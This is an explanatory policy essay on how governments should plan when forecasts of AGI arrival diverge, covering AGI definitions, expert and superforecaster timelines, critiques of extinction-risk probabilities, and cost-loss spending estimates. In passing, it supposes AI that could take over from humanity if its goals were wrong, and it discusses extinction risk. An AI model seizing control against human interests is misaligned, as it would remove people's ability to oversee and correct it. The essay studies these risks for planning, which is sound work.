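# Preparing for AGI now or governing present AI: how to plan when no one knows when AGI will arrive

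## The choice, its terms and how the dispute arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. Some experts expect them to succeed within a few years, others in several decades or never, and a few argue that AGI already exists. Meanwhile, AI systems already in use can treat people unfairly, expose their data or help criminals defraud them. Governments, funders and researchers disagree about how to divide their limited money and attention between preparing for AGI and governing the AI in use today.

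A minister has a fixed budget and room for one bill in the coming legislative session. Some of her officials want her to fund contingency planning for AGI and use the bill to create emergency powers over AI developers. Others want her to pay for inspectors to enforce the existing rules on AI and use the bill to close the gaps in those rules. She can split the money in any proportion, but it is harder to split the bill or the time of the few civil servants who understand AI well enough to draft it. She has to choose even though nobody can tell her when AGI will arrive.

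### What each side would fund

People who want to prepare for AGI usually propose measures of this kind:

- testing of frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons design;
- security for model weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that would let a thief run the model;
- emergency powers, so that an official could order a developer to stop a training run or shut a system down;
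- international agreements on what countries will refrain from building, or will at least tell one another about;
- income support that a government could switch on if machines took over a large share of paid work.

The agenda for AI already in use looks more like ordinary regulation:

- discrimination rules for software that ranks job applicants or borrowers;
- product liability, which makes a company pay when its chatbot or self-driving car injures someone;
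- privacy law covering the data that companies collect to train and run their systems;
- action against fraud, including fraud with cloned voices and faces;
- labour protection for workers whom software hires, monitors or replaces.

Some measures are hard to assign to one list. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and report to a committee of its board. The accord is voluntary and sets no common method of testing. Advocates of AGI preparation have long wanted controls like these, yet these controls apply to models that companies are training and selling now. Income support and labour protection are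 also hard to assign, since a translator who loses her work to software needs help whether or not millions of others lose theirs in the same year.

### AGI, transformative AI, superintelligence and timelines

AGI has several rival definitions, and a system can meet one but not another. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and combined the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The systems they tested scored below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this kind of test requires a system to match people across the whole range of human abilities, and that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were uneven, strong on tasks that required knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

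Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human thinking is not general anyway. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best current systems should already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but agrees that the matter is now debatable. Newer models account for some of the disagreement. Differing definitions account for much of the rest, because a system with one severe weakness fails any test that requires it to match humans at every task.

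Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation. It is defined by its effects on the world rather than by what a system can do. Ord gives three examples of this scale: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers this threshold for planning because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and those that take longer will probably face severe disruption.

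Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. In The Conversation in June 2023, a group of AI researchers defined "super AI" as AI superior to human intelligence on all tasks, and considered it even more speculative than general AI. The federal government has since given the term a second meaning. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that federal agencies must now use the new term in their letters, websites and policy documents, while the statutes they administer keep the old one. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until Congress adopts one, a federal paper on "super intelligence" may be about AI that surpasses human intelligence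 or about an ordinary chatbot.

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is properly a spread of probabilities over many years, though people often state it as one year. The difference is large in practice. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to equal top human experts, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then.

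Ord thinks these terms are useful despite their vague boundaries. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers far below can sensibly plan for the cloud and decide to rope themselves together inside it. The concept becomes less useful as they get closer, and none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered the cloud.

A minister in 2026 may well have to deal with borderline cases of AGI, where the vagueness of the term causes practical trouble. If her bill gives her emergency powers "when AGI exists", a court will have to decide which definition applies, and a developer's lawyers will argue for the most demanding one. A definition based on capability at least allows an inspector to test a model before its release, though a high score does not prove that society is about to change. A definition based on effects covers what she cares about, but statisticians could confirm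 a doubling of technological progress only after it had happened, which is too late for a power meant for prevention. She also cannot compare two experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive until she knows what each of them means by it.

Vague terms also do political harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that disagreement over the meaning of AGI gives people an easy reason to dismiss every serious risk from AI, including those that do not depend on AGI. For example, a model that is good at biology could help a malicious expert make a new biological weapon, even if it is mediocre at everything else. The article also cites Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who suggests thinking about "timelines till things get crazy" instead. Ord chose transformative AI as his threshold for a similar reason, and this approach is more useful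 to a planner than debating which machine counts as AGI.

### From two camps to a public quarrel

By the mid-2010s, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Bill Gates and Elon Musk had drawn wide public attention to superintelligence. Many people who worked on AI disliked the attention. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described their view that superintelligence was at best irrelevant to the problems of existing systems, and quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called it a distraction. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists", who wanted attention for existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it for the radically more powerful AI that might follow. He thought their shared interest in AI gave them grounds to reconcile.

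In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also found two seemingly separate communities and called the separation a mistake. They argued that each side had a practical reason to read the other's work. Policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happened much later, so those who cared about the distant future had a stake in them. Those who worked on privacy or bias could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning.

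A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels themselves. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" combined four different choices: whether to study current or much more advanced systems, immediate or distant effects on society, well-understood or more speculative problems, and harms of every size or chiefly the largest. All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, a current system can have a distant effect if biased software in use today entrenches inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that such cases fell between the camps and got too little study, and they placed most of their own work there.

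These papers did little to prevent the dispute that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development, and soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn publicly about the technology. On 15 May two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), replied that science fiction was being presented as science and that experts had warned of AI's present risks for years. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the best-known text of the dispute in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google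 DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center also wrote that the world must deal with the harms people were already suffering, but the sentence about extinction received more attention.

The journal Nature answered in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and excludes other communities. Both objections concern who gains from the talk, and both could be correct even if the danger were real and close.

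Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who had both held leading posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so had a side of their own, pressed this point in July. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that the journal lacked the expertise to rule the danger out, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They also thought it absurd to say that people cannot worry about two things at once. That is surely right about worrying, but it helps the minister less, because she has only one bill. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, feared that governments might end up managing neither short- nor long-term risks if experts kept confusing the assessment of particular risks with the politics around them. They thought this would be worse than a wrong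 choice between the two agendas.

While this argument went on, the expected arrival of advanced AI moved closer, as Toner (2025) observed in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an essay published on 1 April in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, and that preparation should begin at once because it could take that long. People with "long" timelines answered that nothing pointed to such AI within the next 30 years, and that work on controlling it was premature. By 2025, many people who still had long timelines were themselves saying 10 to 20 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the forecasting group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which Ord uses as his example of a long timeline.

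The sceptics had thus come to accept the dates that the early advocates of preparation had started with. Toner's observation is weak evidence that AGI really is 10 or 20 years away, because it concerns opinion among people who follow AI closely, and people can adopt a view because others around them have. But someone who accepts such a date, and also thinks that laws and institutions take a decade to build, can no longer justify doing nothing just by saying it is too early to prepare.

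### When, how much and what can be done

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: when AGI will come, how much its arrival matters, and what anyone can usefully do beforehand. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an example from 2016. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued against Bostrom's claim that superintelligence could threaten human existence, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never claimed it was imminent. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to answer a question about importance. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important the risk was and whether work on it today could achieve anything.

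People can judge how important AGI is without knowing when it will arrive. Jim Mitre, director of the global risks division at the research organisation RAND, wrote a paper with the engineer Joel Predd on five national security problems that AGI would create. They declined to guess whether it would come in a few years, in a few decades or never, but argued that the consequences would be grave enough for the United States government to take steps now. The judgment also depends on values. Someone who thinks that we owe most to people alive today, or to the worst off among them, may agree with Mitre about every fact and still give AGI a lower priority than he does.

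Even a grave and imminent danger doesn't justify spending money that would change nothing. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made the best-known objection of this sort in 2015, when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody can work productively on that problem because nobody has set foot there. Mitre answers that officials can at least learn what current models do and give them to the people who defend computer networks. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, answer that only an early start lets the public decide whether anyone should pursue AGI at all. Companies are deliberately working towards it, and a public that waits until it arrives may lose the chance to decide.

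Because the questions are separate, the expected date of AGI does not by itself settle the minister's choice. She might believe that AGI is 20 years away and start on a treaty this year because she expects the negotiations to take that long. Or she might expect AGI in three years and still use her bill to address fraud and discrimination, because she thinks no law she could pass in that time would make AGI safer.

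## What forecasts of AGI's arrival can tell a planner

### How to read a timeline

Forecasters usually draw a timeline as a curve, with some probability left over for AGI never arriving. Most curves climb steeply to an early peak and then slope down over several decades. The peak marks the most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, so it covers the dates the forecaster finds reasonably credible.

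Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published one of the best-known probability curves for when AI will equal or beat the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The curve peaks in 2028, but its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord divides the curve by American presidential terms. It implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still.

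A minister can add these figures up to find the chance that a programme will be ready before the AI it is meant for. The chance is 72% if the programme is ready in January 2029, 37% if it is ready in January 2033, and 24% if it is ready in January 2037. If she had heard only the median, 2030, she might have cancelled every project that takes longer than four years, including some with a better than one-in-three chance of being ready in time.

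Ord's own forecast is wider. It covers the arrival of transformative AI, the threshold he prefers for planning. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

Ord gives several reasons for not quoting the median alone. Most people who hear "four years" understand roughly "between three and five years", which is far from what Kokotajlo believes. A named year can also pass without incident and discredit the people who named it. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction although it was meant as an illustration. Single numbers can also make people disagree when their beliefs are compatible. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right on Ord's curve.

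Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution of arrival dates. His first argument is that well-informed people from different fields still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that the others are very unlikely to have a clearer view, and he thinks this assumption is wrong about half the time. His second argument is that most forecasters are unsure of their own forecasts. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both effects in a large set of forecasts about AI. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly half of the variation, and disagreement between experts for the other half. So even an official who knew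 which expert to trust would face much of the uncertainty.

The first argument assumes that the disputants are about equally reliable. If one forecasting method had a proven record, a planner would be right to follow it and narrow her range. No method has such a record, which favours Ord.

A broad range of possible arrival dates for AGI doesn't entitle a planner to choose whichever date suits her. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

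### What the current forecasts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, with answers from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, gives an early 2026 figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

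| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Spread or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought, 2026 | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | AI passes the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | About 2033 | The median was about 2070 in 2020 |
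| Ord, in Forethought, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Only if it happens before 2100, to which they give 80% |
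| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | The same condition, also at 80%; a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027, if science continues undisrupted |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

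The institute's median date of 2050 needs the most careful reading. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same post instead defines it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The experts were also forecasting when most of their fellow panellists would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it did. The 2050 median also assumes that this happens before 2100. The experts give that an 80% chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because medians from different questions do not multiply exactly. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes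 the forecast sound earlier than it is.

Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it affects society. By their account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Metaculus has to choose criteria that someone can check, so its target is narrower and its date is probably earlier.

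But differing definitions cannot explain the whole spread. Kokotajlo sets a higher bar for skill than the institute does, top experts rather than professionals at the 90th percentile, yet his median is 20 years earlier. The institute's conditions on cost, availability and agreement may add several years, but probably not 20. Experts also disagree when the question is precise. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 question about whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

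Much of the 69-year gap between the two results from Grace and colleagues is probably due to wording rather than to a difference of definition. According to AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, the first question was about AI that can accomplish every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was about when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but the surveyed researchers put them 69 years apart. This suggests that many had no settled view of either date.

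The RAND review obscures this point. Language models wrote most of its prose, and although its human authors say they verified the references, some of its descriptions do not match the sources. Its dates for the survey are correct, but two errors make the gap between them look more reasonable than it is. First, the review explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts asked only what could be built, and in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the question about every task included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Second, one passage describes that question as asking when machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, wording that the review elsewhere attributes to a different survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016).

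Experts disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a pilot study on the chance that the next few years would fit as much progress into two years as took place in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen, and those at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did. Nobody has yet settled this question, and a planner would have to do so before knowing which of the dates in the table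 to believe.

### Which estimates have moved

Most estimates have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The Metaculus median moved almost four decades earlier between 2020 and early 2026. Erdil's estimate has also moved earlier since 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their timelines in recent years. It also judged none of the forecasts especially reliable, and concluded that they neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

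Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. The size of that move is uncertain because the two medians use different definitions. Ord gives the 2027 median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, and the 2030 median is for AI that matches top experts. Sarma and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in late 2025 that AGI was a decade away. They still think the overall trend is toward earlier dates, since medians of 2050 or later were common five years before.

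Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show the same trend, which would be strong evidence if the methods were independent. But the review that cites this agreement as support for the trend also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. People who answer surveys and people who post on Metaculus read about the same new models in the same week. Their agreement shows that recent progress surprised nearly everybody, but it is weaker evidence for a date than several independent confirmations would be.

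### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster, they write, can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution reveal little about whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligent machine. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to guess the probability of extinction from AI.

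Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of very small risks, because no record could show skill at making them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same except that she gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Telling them apart would require comparing their scores under a standard rule. If the lower limit is ε, their average scores under the logarithmic rule differ by only about ε², while random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. The comparison therefore needs about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it needs about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

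Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The blogger titotal gives a similar reason for doubt in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny risk of extinction, but that figure would describe current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

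Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept. A guess isn't such a reason, even if it turns out to be right, especially when the restriction is burdensome and falls mainly on some of them.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers help people see where they disagree and what would change their minds, and let them follow a risk as news comes in. The Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% on 15 December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. Her example supports using numbers for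 an event a few weeks away, with troops already at the border, but it offers less support for using them for extinction, because nobody will ever be able to check those forecasts.

A reader commenting on the original essay raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The commenter asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter would also want those policies to help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That principle is defensible in a liberal democracy, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

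All of this concerns the chance of catastrophe, and only some of it applies to the date of AGI. The argument about scoring applies to tiny probabilities, not to 28% in one presidential term. Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because people can check them and learn whom to trust. They object instead to how forecasting questions define AGI. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it nearly useless, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A question that everyone can check tends to be too narrow to matter to a minister.

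### How good the methods are

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timelines for a different reason. AGI has not arrived, or at least nobody has agreed that it has, so no one has a record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Nobody knows whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

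The influential models are no better tested. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI developers would be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs, by several measures, and obtained a median of about 2050. Analysts who later updated similar models with newer trends got dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change to one assumption can move the result by decades. No independent team has systematically tried to reproduce the results or find where the models fail. Sarma and colleagues rate the growth of computing power, the flow of investment and the shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI.

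Anyone can at least check benchmark forecasts against the results. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year ends, but most of the growth they predicted had appeared before the survey closed.

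If forecasts of a test score prove too low, that alone would not show that the same forecasters' dates for AGI are too late. Forecasters may also read too much into a high score, because rapid progress on a test can overstate progress in general. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, the best-known model of the time scored about 43%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the level of human experts. Yet in one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed answer options from the questions and GPT-4 guessed the missing options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the test during training.

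Some forecasters also gain from their own forecasts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI attract investment and attention because they concern a vague future and are hard to check. This fits some company statements better than others. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is soon enough to check if people can agree on what counts. But he still has a stake in the forecast, and Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most heavily often give the earliest dates. Their spending therefore doesn't independently confirm their predictions. According to Murphy and colleagues, the great majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings.

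### A range instead of a date

A planner can still use these forecasts if she compares them around the same date. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 76% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037. Ord gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038. The institute's experts give roughly a 20% chance of their version of AGI by 2039. The three forecasts have different targets, and no forecaster has a better track record than the others, so she has no good reason to pick one number. Averaging them would hide how far apart they are.

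Ord's one-in-five chance within five years is far too large for a government to treat as zero. Yet even Kokotajlo gives at least a one-in-ten chance that expert-level AI will not exist by 2050, and the institute's experts give about a 60% chance that AGI, on their definition, will not exist by then. A plan that works only if AGI comes by 2030, or only if it doesn't, would fail in an outcome that these forecasters consider possible, and nobody has shown them to be wrong.

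She can also ask forecasters more useful questions than when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected date would move under a different level of investment or a new agreement between countries. The answers would rest on the same untested methods, but they would at least concern a decision she can make.

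## The cost of preparing against the cost of being unprepared

### The cost-loss rule

A planner can act even when estimates of an event's probability vary widely, if she only needs to know whether the probability is above some threshold. Weather forecasters have a rule for finding that threshold, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain the rule in *Decisions, decisions…!*. Suppose that bad weather would cause a loss L, that a precaution costing C would prevent the loss, and that the forecast gives the weather a probability p. The average loss without the precaution is pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%. A governor can therefore be right to evacuate a coastal city even though the hurricane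 will probably miss it.

A minister has to change the rule in two ways before using it for AGI. Preparation will rarely prevent the whole loss, so she has to multiply the loss by the share the programme would avert. She could also spend the money on other things, so the programme's benefit has to exceed its cost and the programme has to be a better use of the money than the best alternative.

The rule gives the lowest average cost over many decisions. A road authority that salts its roads will face hundreds of frosts, but AGI will arrive once at most, so the minister can't count on later decisions about AGI to make up for a mistake in this one. The rule is still reasonable to follow, because governments make many one-off decisions of this kind, about floods, epidemics and wars, and it does well across all of them.

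### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A preparation programme costs 10 billion. If AGI arrived during the period the programme covers while the country was unprepared, the loss would average 1,000 billion across good and bad outcomes. The programme would avert 5% of that, or 50 billion. It breaks even when the chance of arrival is 20%, because 20% of 50 billion is 10 billion.

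Now suppose the same 10 billion would avert 15 billion of present harm if spent on enforcing existing rules against fraud and discrimination. The programme is then the better choice only if the chance of arrival is above 30%. At 25%, the programme is still worth more than it costs, but the minister should spend the money on enforcement.

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival needed to cover the cost | Chance needed to beat the present-harm programme |
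|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% |
| The programme averts 20% of the loss | 5% | 7.5% |
| The programme averts 2.5% of the loss | 40% | 60% |
| The programme averts 1% of the loss | 100% | Impossible |
| The loss is 2,000 billion | 10% | 15% |
| The loss is 500 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Enforcement would avert 25 billion of present harm | 20% | 50% |

Halving the loss has the same effect on the threshold as halving the share averted. The inputs differ in how uncertain they are. Current forecasts for the late 2030s run from about 20% to 76%, so the highest is less than four times the lowest. Officials could disagree much more widely about a new programme's effect, and lowering that effect from 20% to 1% raises the threshold from 7.5% to 150%, which no forecast could reach. The share averted helps the minister choose between AGI programmes because it can differ from one to another, whereas the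 size of the loss, which may be just as uncertain, is the same for all of them.

### Jones's estimate for the United States

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also used the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a statistical life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

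In his model, the catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a ten-year period. With no spending, the risk is 1%, and half of that risk cannot be prevented. Spending reduces the other half with diminishing returns, and spending a full year's GDP would halve it. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

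Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk and 0% to 100% for the preventable share. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. He couldn't give an exact figure but said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

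Jones derives an approximate test that shows why the best amount to spend is sometimes zero. The test multiplies three numbers: the share of the preventable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of the lives exposed to the preventable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if the product is greater than 1. In the main case the numbers are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If people could prevent only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

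The best level of spending depends less on when a catastrophe would come than on whether the spending works. When Jones moved the catastrophe from five years away to 20, the best annual spending fell from 16.9% of GDP to 10.2%. When he reduced the share of the risk that spending can prevent from 80% to 20%, it fell from 20.8% to 5.9%. In a rougher calculation in the same paper, the best spending is about 1.8% of GDP. It is lower because Jones assumes there that 1% more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its level, compared with about 0.275% in the main case.

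Jones has no data on how well such spending works, so he tries many values. The 65% is therefore a share of the combinations he chose to consider, not the probability that the United States should spend 1% of its GDP. The model also includes no specific projects, and someone would have to find $310 billion worth of useful ones every year.

### Shulman and Thornley's list of projects

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose specific projects for the United States to fund over ten years: vaccines, protective equipment, the detection of new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect these projects to cost less than $400 billion in total and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at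 least five billion people.

Since such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate the government's regulatory office tells agencies to use. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the case doesn't rely on concern for future generations.

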